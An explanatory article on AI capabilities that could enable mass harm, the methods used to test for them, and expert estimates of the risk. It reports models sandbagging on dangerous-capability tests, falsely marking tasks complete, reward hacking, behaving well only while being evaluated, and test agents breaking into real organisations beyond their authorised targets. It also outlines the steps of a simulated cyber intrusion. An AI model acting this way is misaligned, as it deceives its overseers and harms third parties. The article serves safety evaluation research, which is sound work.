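# AI capabilities that could enable mass harm: cyber-offence, persuasion, self-proliferation, situational awareness and deception

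## What makes a capability dangerous, and how it is tested

In AI safety, a dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that would be useful for causing harm on a very large scale. Researchers use the term mostly for general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude, which learn from huge collections of text and other data and can then write, program, translate and plan. These abilities emerge during training rather than being programmed individually, and developers often find out what a model can do only by trying it. Many of the abilities have both helpful and harmful uses. For example, the ability to find flaws in a program is useful both for fixing it and for breaking into it.

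A model can do more harm when it can act as well as talk. Developers now connect models to tools and run them as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little human help. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Much of the research on large-scale harm concerns five abilities: cyber-offence, persuasion, deception, self-proliferation (roughly, spreading to new computers without human help) and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances). Developers, government institutes and nonprofits test for these abilities, and some company policies and laws require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability.

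### The 2023 list

The usual starting point is *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper by 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and research institutes. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued that developers already tested their models for bias and toxic language and should now test them for capabilities that could lead to catastrophe. They call a risk extreme if the harm would be very large even relative to how widely the system is used, and they offer two criteria. The first is the scale of impact, meaning tens of thousands of lives lost or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. The second is disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states or the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments. The second criterion is much looser (a serious decline in the quality of public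 debate would count), and it is the one that harm from persuasion would most likely have to meet.

They then list nine capabilities, without claiming that the list is complete.

| Capability | What it could include |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Finding and exploiting flaws, working unnoticed inside a network, planting subtle bugs in code |
| Deception | Telling believable falsehoods, predicting the effect of a lie, keeping track of what to withhold |
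| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting beliefs, even towards falsehoods; getting people to act as they otherwise would not |
| Political strategy | Planning for influence in settings with many actors |
| Weapons acquisition | Gaining access to existing weapons or helping to build new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Making plans of many dependent steps and adapting them to obstacles |
| AI development | Building new AI systems, or adapting existing ones to risky tasks |
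| Situational awareness | Telling training, testing and deployment apart; knowing who built the model and where it runs |
| Self-proliferation | Breaking out of the local environment, earning money, buying computing power, running other AI systems |

Some of these capabilities need more precise definitions before anyone can test for them. Cyber-offence means finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems and acting inside them afterwards, so an agent that can break in but do nothing further has only part of the ability. Persuasion means changing what people believe or do through communication, whether by fair or unfair means, and includes changing a voter's mind with an honest argument. Deception means causing a false belief in someone in order to reach a goal, which excludes simple errors such as getting a date wrong. Self-proliferation means getting out of the original environment,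 obtaining computers and money, and running further copies without human help. Setting up a working copy on another machine, which researchers call self-replication, is only one part of this, so a model that can do it may not be capable of self-proliferation. Situational awareness includes evaluation awareness, which means recognising when a task is a test.

The other four abilities matter here mainly for what they add. Weapons acquisition provides a physical means of killing. Political strategy allows a system that can sway individuals to win and hold influence among parties or states. Long-horizon planning allows it to combine separate steps into an operation. AI development shortens the time until a later system has all the other abilities.

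METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that AI development at the company was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, and that help from AI models explained most of the speed-up. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, however, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can hardly settle the matter because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

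To judge a particular model against the list, Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers treat it as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Because of that assumption, a developer cannot dismiss a worrying test result by saying that most customers are decent or that the model has behaved well so far. Those points matter later, as safeguards, and the developer then needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance about the model's behaviour. The rule covers the whole profile of abilities, since the riskiest scenarios combine several, and a human user, a hired crowdworker or another AI system can supply an ability the model lacks. Somebody still has to judge whether the abilities would suffice, because nobody has a tested recipe for a catastrophe to compare them against.

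### Three routes to harm

A dangerous capability can lead to harm in three ways. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm. In misalignment, the system causes harm by pursuing aims, or using means, that its developers and users did not intend. In system failure, harm results from error rather than from malice or unintended aims, such as when engineers misconfigure an environment or the system misidentifies the one it is in.

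An AI agent that is very good at finding flaws in software could cause harm through misuse, misalignment or system failure. In a case of misuse, a criminal gets hold of the agent and asks it to find a way into a hospital's network. In a second case, the agent has a legitimate task, such as raising a program's score on a benchmark. It gets stuck and exploits a flaw in the machine that does the scoring, because that is the shortest way to a high score. This is misalignment because nobody wanted a break-in, and the users would have forbidden it if they had thought to. In a case of system failure, engineers tell the agent to break into a simulated network as an exercise but accidentally leave a connection to the open internet. Following its instructions, the agent attacks a real company's server that it mistakes for part of the exercise.

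All three cases involve the same skill but need mostly different remedies. Screening customers helps against the criminal, but not with the benchmark or the exercise. Training the agent to respect its limits helps with the benchmark, but it may not help at all in the exercise, because there the agent believes the server is within those limits.

Shevlane and colleagues covered only misuse and misalignment. They excluded structural risks, which depend especially on how AI interacts with wider social, political and economic forces. They also excluded models that perform important tasks incompetently, because they judged that existing tests of accuracy and robustness suit that problem best. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a database built at MIT that has a wider scope. It sorts 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications into 24 subdomains. Subdomain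 7.2, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", covers systems that "develop, access, or are provided with capabilities that increase their potential to cause ...". It lists eight abilities, which are those on the 2023 list except long-horizon planning, and attributes the possible harm to "malicious human actors, misaligned AI systems, or failure in the AI system".

The wider wording fits agents better. In 2023, "incompetence" suggested a model too weak for its job, which an accuracy test can catch. The agent in the misconfigured exercise is extremely competent but wrong about one fact. It would have scored full marks on a test of how accurately it finds flaws, and the more capable it is, the worse the consequences of its mistake.

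The repository's subdomains still overlap. Subdomain 4.2 covers people who use AI for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, 7.1 covers systems that pursue their own goals and may use dangerous capabilities to do so, and 7.3 covers lack of capability or robustness. One event could fit any of them. The overlap shows in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms, which classifies incidents automatically under an earlier version of the same scheme. In a copy from July 2026, 261 incidents fall under AI system safety, failures and limitations, and 253 of those are labelled "lack of capability or robustness", leaving eight for the rest of the domain, including dangerous capabilities. The database records events rather than what AI systems are able to do, and an attack by a person using an AI system would naturally be filed under malicious actors. The small count is therefore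 not proof that dangerous capabilities rarely matter.

### From threat model to verdict

An evaluation starts with a threat model, a concrete account of who or what does the harm, to whom and by which steps. For example, a criminal group without expert members might use an agent to disable a regional utility. The group would need to find a weakness, turn it into a working attack, move through the network and avoid detection until the end. Testers then ask which of those steps the group could not manage alone, because an agent that helps only with the easy ones adds little to the danger.

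Testers then choose tasks to represent the steps. Nobody can try the attack on a real utility, so testers may use a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising and scoring attacks. Shevlane and colleagues ask for tasks across a wide range of difficulty, so that scores rise visibly as models approach a dangerous level of capability instead of jumping from zero to the maximum between two releases. These tasks are always imperfect substitutes. A simulated network may have no staff watching it, and a task that can be scored automatically is more clearly defined than most real ones.

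The testers then have to get the best performance they can from the model through prompting, tools, extra computing or further training, which they call elicitation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff do this. They first use a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then move to a separate, larger test set, so that they don't fit their set-up to the tasks they want to score.

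METR then launches six independent runs of the agent on each task, about 1,000 in all, each with a limit on time and on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve reward hacking, in which the agent gets a good score without doing the task. Several people review the flagged runs. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

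Repeating trials matters because a test with only a few can miss a capability that an attacker could exploit by trying more often. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that succeeds one time in ten has about a 53% chance of failing six trials in a row (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53), but an attacker who can make twenty attempts has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. By the usual 95% standard, six straight failures rule out only success rates above roughly 39%.

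A score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks are, so METR pays people to do them and times their work. These contractors are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It relies on expert estimates for some tasks that lack reliable human times. Other threat models call for other comparisons. For the criminal group, the natural one would be between novices who have the agent and novices who have only a search engine.

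The last step is to judge whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a policy or law requires stronger safeguards. Testers have no formula for deciding from a table of success rates whether a model could help to disable a utility. METR used more than scores when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 for the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of the model's written reasoning, which found many cases of cheating but indicated that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. According to the report, OpenAI also filled in an "assurance checklist" meant to expose anything that might make the measurements misleading, so the judgement rested partly on answers from the company whose model was being tested.

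### Capability, propensity and the meaning of a failed test

The procedure so far measures what a model can do when asked. Propensity is how likely a model is to use an ability harmfully without being asked. To test for it, testers give the model an ordinary job and an opportunity to misbehave, then watch what it does. Shevlane and colleagues suggest checking whether a model pursues long-term goals it wasn't given, seeks power, resists being shut down, or joins with other AI systems against human interests. They also suggest checking whether it resists malicious users.

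*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its new flagship model, reports results from an evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI built the evaluation after a July incident in which its test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra in none. These results measure how the models behaved rather than what they were capable of, so the fall is compatible with OpenAI's claim that Astra is the stronger model at cybersecurity.

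This zero is limited evidence of safety, because the developer reported it in a launch announcement and designed the test with a particular failure in mind. More generally, one success is enough to show that a model has a capability, but testers can't establish good conduct that way, because it has to hold in every situation the model will ever meet and they see only a sample. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a model's statement that it doesn't object to being shut down is no evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it. A model that recognises a test can also behave well for as long as the test lasts.

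Success on a capability test is stronger evidence than failure. An agent that completes a task without cheating can do it, but one that fails might succeed with a different prompt, other tools or a larger budget. The standard example is GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. Shevlane and colleagues call such undiscovered ability a capability overhang. An agent may also fail because its safety training makes it refuse, because a tool breaks or because it runs out of tokens. A determined user might remove all of these obstacles, particularly with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further.

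When a model fails to break into a test network, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the testers tried to make it succeed. Shevlane and colleagues recommend using prompting and further training to bring out latent abilities. They also recommend testing at several points in development, because results from the finished, safety-trained product may reveal little about the underlying model. Even strong elicitation cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, though it can make this plausible in a way that weak elicitation cannot.

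### What testing cannot find, and what it can break

Shevlane and colleagues announce "at least five limitations" of model evaluation and then number six:

1. Risk depends on factors outside the model, such as tools that appear after the test or how resilient society proves to be.
2. Nobody can anticipate every path to extreme harm, least of all the paths that a highly capable model might invent.
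3. Some properties are hard to detect, among them capability overhang and deceptive alignment, in which a situationally aware model deliberately shows the desired behaviour during evaluation.
4. Some abilities emerge only in larger models, so tests on small ones give poor warning.
5. The system of external evaluators and auditors is underdeveloped.
6. People may trust the results too much and release risky models under a false sense of security.

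On the fifth point, outside evaluation now exists, but it depends on the goodwill of the companies being evaluated. Anthropic has said that it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, though Mother Jones notes that such access still depends on company policies. Testers working on those terms can see a great deal but may be unable to share it with anyone.

The paper also lists hazards of testing itself. Evaluations can spread the abilities they test for. Others can learn from published results what is possible, train models on datasets of dangerous tasks, and use the same techniques to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. A model trained to be dangerous for research is also a hazard in itself. Sharing results can intensify competition if a developer who learns that a rival is ahead cuts its own safety work to catch up. Developers may also train models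 to pass the known tests, by accident or on purpose, which improves the models only superficially. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and suggest keeping some evaluations private.

The fourth hazard is harm during the test. In 2023 evaluators from the Alignment Research Center used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. According to the paper, a badly run test of self-proliferation could lead to actual proliferation. That risk seems more serious now that test agents have attacked real organisations.

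### How long a task agents can complete

Long-horizon planning, the ability that the MIT entry drops, has the best-known measurement of all. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time, where "length" means the time a human expert needs. METR fits a curve to the results on all its tasks. In a simple form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

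where t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, and it does not tell how long an agent works; on tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. Nor does a horizon of two hours mean that the agent does every two-hour task half the time. METR put GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

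By early 2026, models were becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, many of which had only guesses for how long humans would take, and the newest model solved nearly all the test's tasks. In May, METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

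*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, reports new measurements and adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information. If that pace held for a year, the length would grow tenfold.

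In the update, models do much worse on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its employees considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work too. On evaluation design, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

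The growth rate of METR's time horizon deserves more trust than any single value of the horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The choice of tasks also matters. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it acknowledged that it had no rigid criteria for selecting tasks and that the quantity it was estimating had shifted slightly as a result.

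A harder objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026 edition) estimates that, in the company's own research work, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. These figures suggest that agents would succeed half the time on tasks of very roughly two or three hours, far short of a working week. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but 25% of those in writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

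At 80% reliability, Naam puts the real-world horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting the figure upward himself, and nine minutes inside Google. Estimates for METR's scale, extrapolated from a general capability index, are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR's human times come from people new to the task, while someone who knows the code may need as little as a tenth of the time. Correcting for that tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four. It also wouldn't explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

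The danger a model poses depends partly on which kind of work a harmful operation resembles. Breaking into a computer is easy to check because the agent either gains access or does not, and METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks. Political strategy is much more like the judgement-heavy work that models still do badly. The long time horizons will probably carry over to cyber-offence sooner than to political strategy, though a real network has defenders and most test tasks do not.

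The ability to complete long tasks makes an AI's other abilities more dangerous, because serious harm nearly always takes a chain of actions. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced task length as a measure, METR observed that agents seemed to struggle with stringing actions together more than they lacked the skill for single steps. Suppose each step succeeds with probability q and one failure ruins the whole task. An agent then completes a chain of n steps with probability qⁿ. At 99% per step, it gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time; at 99.9%, about 90%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth also makes the chain that the agent completes half the time ten times as long, from about 69 steps to about 693. This calculation is crude, since real agents can notice a mistake and recover, but it shows how an agent could start finishing operations that used to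 fail halfway without any single skill improving much. This matters for self-proliferation, which is by definition a chain of actions, and for persuasion, where it could let an agent keep up a relationship for weeks rather than send one convincing message.

The ability to complete longer tasks also increases the risk from all three routes to harm. A malicious user needs fewer skilled accomplices, a misaligned agent can do more between receiving its instructions and the next human check, and a false belief can affect more of the work before anyone notices it. The level of reliability that matters depends on the operation. A 50% horizon is a fair guide for an attacker who can fail and try again with few consequences, whereas a copy of a model trying to stay hidden from watchful administrators might need to get nearly every step right. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one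 would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

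## How 272 experts ranked the risks

A test can show that an agent completes a task, but not how likely mass harm is to follow. Most AI risks also have no record of past disasters from which to calculate a frequency, so researchers who want a number ask experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks for 2025 to 2030. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", a category from the MIT repository, ranked highest. On average, the experts who rated it put the probability of catastrophe at 21.5% if companies and governments carry on as they are. That estimate depends heavily on how the researchers framed the question and whom they asked.

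### How the survey worked

In a Delphi study, researchers question a panel several times and, between rounds, show members each other's answers and reasons so that they can revise their own. Members stay anonymous, so well-known experts have less influence on the rest, and sharing reasons can clear up disagreements that come only from reading a definition differently. This panel answered in September, October and November 2025, well before test agents attacked real organisations in the summer of 2026. The form already contained each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

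The team invited people from its database of authors, conference attendees and referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. It also approached professional networks and let experts volunteer through a public form. To qualify, a participant needed two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. About 45% of the panel worked at universities and only 4% at frontier AI companies. Most (79%) came from Europe or North America.

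Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was. The levels covered ten areas of harm, including physical harm and financial loss.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
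| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

An outcome could also count as catastrophic if it caused intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as a global collapse of democracy or a worldwide loss of privacy.

Each expert did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

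### The results

| Risk | Catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | Experts claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% | 80 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% | 68 |
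| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | between 5% and 10% | 71 |

These five had the highest average severity. *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart from MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, explains that the average is the sum of each severity level, from 1 to 5, multiplied by its probability. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competitive dynamics all score 3.49. The catastrophe column is more informative, because the average gives the step from severe to catastrophic the same weight as the step from negligible to minor and so hides the difference in the worst cases.

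Even there, the top two risks are tied, because their intervals overlap almost completely and the two figures come from partly different groups of people. When the researchers let all 272 experts name their three greatest concerns, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. Power centralisation and large-scale disinformation also ranked above dangerous capabilities.

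The two leading categories also overlap a lot. Saeri and colleagues put harm under weapons and cyberattacks if a human has to use the AI to cause it, and under dangerous capabilities if it could come about through misuse, misalignment or accident. One might expect the second category to score clearly higher because it allows for more routes to disaster, but it scores only half a point higher. The more likely explanation is that the experts didn't apply the distinction very strictly. They may instead have thought that misalignment and accident add little to the danger from people, but that is hard to believe because the panel's figure for misalignment as a separate risk was about 17%.

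Competitive dynamics means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. Unlike the two leading risks, it would cause damage through some other risk on the list. It also fell the most of the three under mitigation, by more than half, compared with a little over two fifths for the other two. The researchers never asked which measures would work, so they say the design can't show that a race is easier to control than a capability.

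### How far the experts disagreed

The intervals in the table show the uncertainty in the panel's average, and individual answers varied far more. If nearly all of the 120 experts rated dangerous capabilities, an interval of 16.9% to 26.4% implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points, which is larger than the average of 21.5%. Since answers can't be below zero, a spread that wide usually means many low answers and a minority of very high ones. For example, if three quarters of the panel said 8% and one quarter said 62%, the average would be 21.5% and the spread nearly as large. The typical expert's answer was therefore probably well below 21.5%.

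This fits the pattern of disagreement that Saeri and colleagues report. Experts differed most over how likely the catastrophic level was, and they disagreed more about dangerous capabilities than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. The researchers did not define consensus for severity, but they did for other questions. On one of those, the panel agreed that the national security sector is extremely vulnerable to dangerous capabilities.

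### Adding up the probabilities

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. Suppose that each had exactly 10% and that they were independent. The chance of escaping all 18 would then be 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

Hardly anyone who works on these risks talks as if a catastrophe by 2030 were that close to certain, so the calculation, its inputs, or both must be wrong.

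The assumption that the categories are independent is probably the error. If someone used AI to design a pathogen that killed two million people, the event would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks. It might also count under competitive dynamics, if a developer had rushed the model's release, and under governance failure, if no law had prevented it, so one catastrophe could be counted four times. If the 18 categories represented only six separate dangers, the same calculation would give 47%.

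Shared causes have a similar effect. A race between developers would raise several risks together, so the catastrophes would tend to happen together. For the same individual estimates, that lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe but raises the chance of several. Without knowing how the risks are connected, we can only say that the chance of at least one is no lower than the largest single estimate, 21.5%, and that the survey doesn't rule out 100%.

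Even after correcting for overlap, each 10% estimate may be too high. People who choose a career in AI risk and then volunteer for a survey about it are probably more worried than other specialists. Each also rated only the fields they had picked, where their worries may be greatest. Earlier research found that subject experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. If the right figure for each risk were 3%, then even with 18 independent risks, the chance of at least one occurring would be only 42%. Experts can also underestimate risks, but the known biases mostly raise their estimates.

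The researchers share most of these doubts. They describe their percentages as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and 10% as a reference level that some risks would cross if the wording changed slightly. They did not assess the joint probability, and they think catastrophes are likely to be correlated. In the study's press release, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), they advise against combining the figures. They also say that the averages agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but by that standard an average of 21.5% would agree with a forecast of about 2%. Forecasters in one tournament gave estimates of 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030, but for a far worse event, the death of 800 million people.

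In the same press release, Neil Thompson, who directs the research group, says that nuclear power or aviation would never get away with risks of 10%. The comparison fairly conveys how worried the experts are, but aviation estimates can be checked against a long record of accidents, and the panel had nothing comparable for most of its 24 risks.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The threshold for "catastrophic" harm is lower than the word suggests. Losses of $100 billion were enough, so an expert could put points on that level without expecting any deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* nonetheless reported that the experts saw a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". Equating $100 billion with the alternative threshold of a million deaths values each life at $100,000, and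 the researchers concede that their thresholds may not be equivalent across kinds of harm.

Some experts also added up losses over the whole five years. One wrote that AI-assisted cyberattacks already cost far more than $20 billion a year, and another made a similar claim about scams. At that rate, losses would reach $100 billion by 2030 without any single disaster. The researchers had raised the threshold from $10 billion after a pilot because some existing harms already exceeded that figure. Two experts can therefore both answer 20% when one is estimating the chance that cumulative losses reach the threshold and the other is estimating the chance of a single disaster that large.

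The survey asked how much harm would occur "from" each AI risk but had no baseline without AI, so it can't show how much of that harm would have happened anyway. After Slattery (2026), one of the study's core researchers, announced the results in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader named Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. If the answer is "not much", he suggested, AI may simply have become associated with dangers that already existed. This objection is strongest for fraud and ordinary cybercrime, and much weaker for self-proliferation, which can't happen without an AI system.

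### The evidence for each ability

Experts did not rate the five abilities separately, which is the survey's biggest limitation for comparing them. "Dangerous capabilities" groups all five with weapons acquisition, political strategy and AI development, so a respondent who feared only cyber-offence would have rated the same category as one who feared only deception. One expert justified a high rating with casualties from AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine, which have little to do with most of the list. The neighbouring categories don't help, since one combines cyberattacks with nuclear and biological weapons.

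A review of research can at least treat the five capabilities separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the science for governments, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly.

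Cyber-offence has the strongest evidence from outside the laboratory. According to Bengio and colleagues, security analyses by AI companies indicate that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in their operations. The press release, carried by the news agency AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, adds that an AI agent placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025. But the trade publication TechInformed quotes the review's judgement that attacks without human help "remain limited", because agents lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors. The review made that judgement in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face.

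The evidence on persuasion comes mainly from experiments, in which Bengio and colleagues find that AI-generated content can be as effective as text written by people. Experiments can measure changes of opinion quite precisely, but showing that such changes could lead to mass harm requires much further argument.

The evidence on deception also comes from staged situations. Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026), a secondary summary of the review, describes a test in which models learned that a high score on dangerous abilities might lead to restrictions. Some then underperformed on purpose. In another test, models given unrealistic tasks falsely marked them as complete. These results show that the behaviour can occur, but they provide little evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

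On situational awareness, Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell tests apart from real use, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Self-proliferation has the least evidence of the five capabilities. The review covers much of it under loss of control. According to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, another secondary summary, the review concludes that current systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. The claim that they lack these capabilities is based on what models have failed to do in tests, so it would look stronger than it is if a model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed.

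## Cyber-offence in a simulated company network

In 2025 one group ran an espionage campaign largely through an AI coding agent. Incidents like this are a poor measure of what AI models can do, because outsiders seldom learn what the agent tried and where it failed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, therefore builds simulated networks for models to attack. The best known is "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a break-in at a company. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. No publicly released model had completed it before April 2026, and by December two models had solved a much harder range.

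### Inside "The Last Ones"

AISI's earlier tests were mostly capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player exploits a weakness in one system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that the institute wanted a different kind of test because these challenges were too simple and unrealistic and hardly represented the monitoring that a real intruder has to get past. The challenges also tested skills one at a time, whereas an intruder has to string dozens of actions together across many machines.

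The simulated company has about 20 machines in four sections. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) outlines the attack. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network and has to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. On the way, it maps the network, exploits weaknesses, steals login details and moves from machine to machine. It also has to take apart an unfamiliar program to learn how it works, and set up further access for itself. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, grouped under nine milestones.

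AISI scores each run by how far the agent gets through the 32 steps, and also counts the runs that reach the end. The average number of steps helps compare models that never finish. The number of complete runs is closer to what a victim would care about, although a real intruder can do a lot of damage before reaching the last machine.

Each run gets up to 100 million tokens, counting what the model reads as well as what it writes. When the running text grows too long, the model summarises the earlier part and carries on from the summary. The agent has ordinary security tools and a simple scaffold, and it gets no signal that it is partway there. At list prices a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

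This network has no security staff or defensive software, and an agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off alarms elsewhere. The designers also planted a sequence of weaknesses that leads to the database, so a route always exists, though a real company's network might not have one.

### From half an attack to a whole one

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It also succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes systems that run industrial equipment.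 However, it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure is weak evidence that it could not attack the industrial systems.

Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. Both versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, so anyone tracking only new products would have missed the change.

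By August, four publicly released closed models had solved the range, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved it once in 10 attempts and averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. These figures come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

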